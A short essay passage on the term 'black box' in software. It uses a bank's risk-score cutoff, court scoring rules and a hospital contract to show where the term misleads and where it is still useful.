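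The bank example shows why this criticism is partly right. Suppose the bank's program gives each applicant a risk score, and the manager has decided to refuse everyone above 0.7. An applicant who scored 0.72 could read the whole program without finding the reason for her refusal, because the limit is in a memo on the manager's desk. But the comparison with Ryle's visitor goes too far, because code can also matter politically, and people can sometimes learn what is at stake by reading it. A defendant who learns that a court's scoring rule adds points for his age knows what to object to. The picture is also accurate for some systems, such as the bomb-sight, which was in a sealed case.

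The term is still useful between people who understand it the same way. A programmer who tells a colleague to treat a module as a black box saves them both time. Misunderstanding is more likely when people from different fields talk to each other. Byrnes credits Charles Foster with persuading him that different fields use "black box" and "white box" differently, and Pope and Soares misunderstood each other for roughly this reason.

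Sometimes people can't drop the term because something important depends on it. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples. If a hospital's contract forbids "black-box software", the hospital and its supplier can't settle a disagreement about a program by using other words, since they still have to decide whether the contract allows the program. They would have done better to define the term in the contract, for example by requiring the supplier to explain any dose the program recommends.
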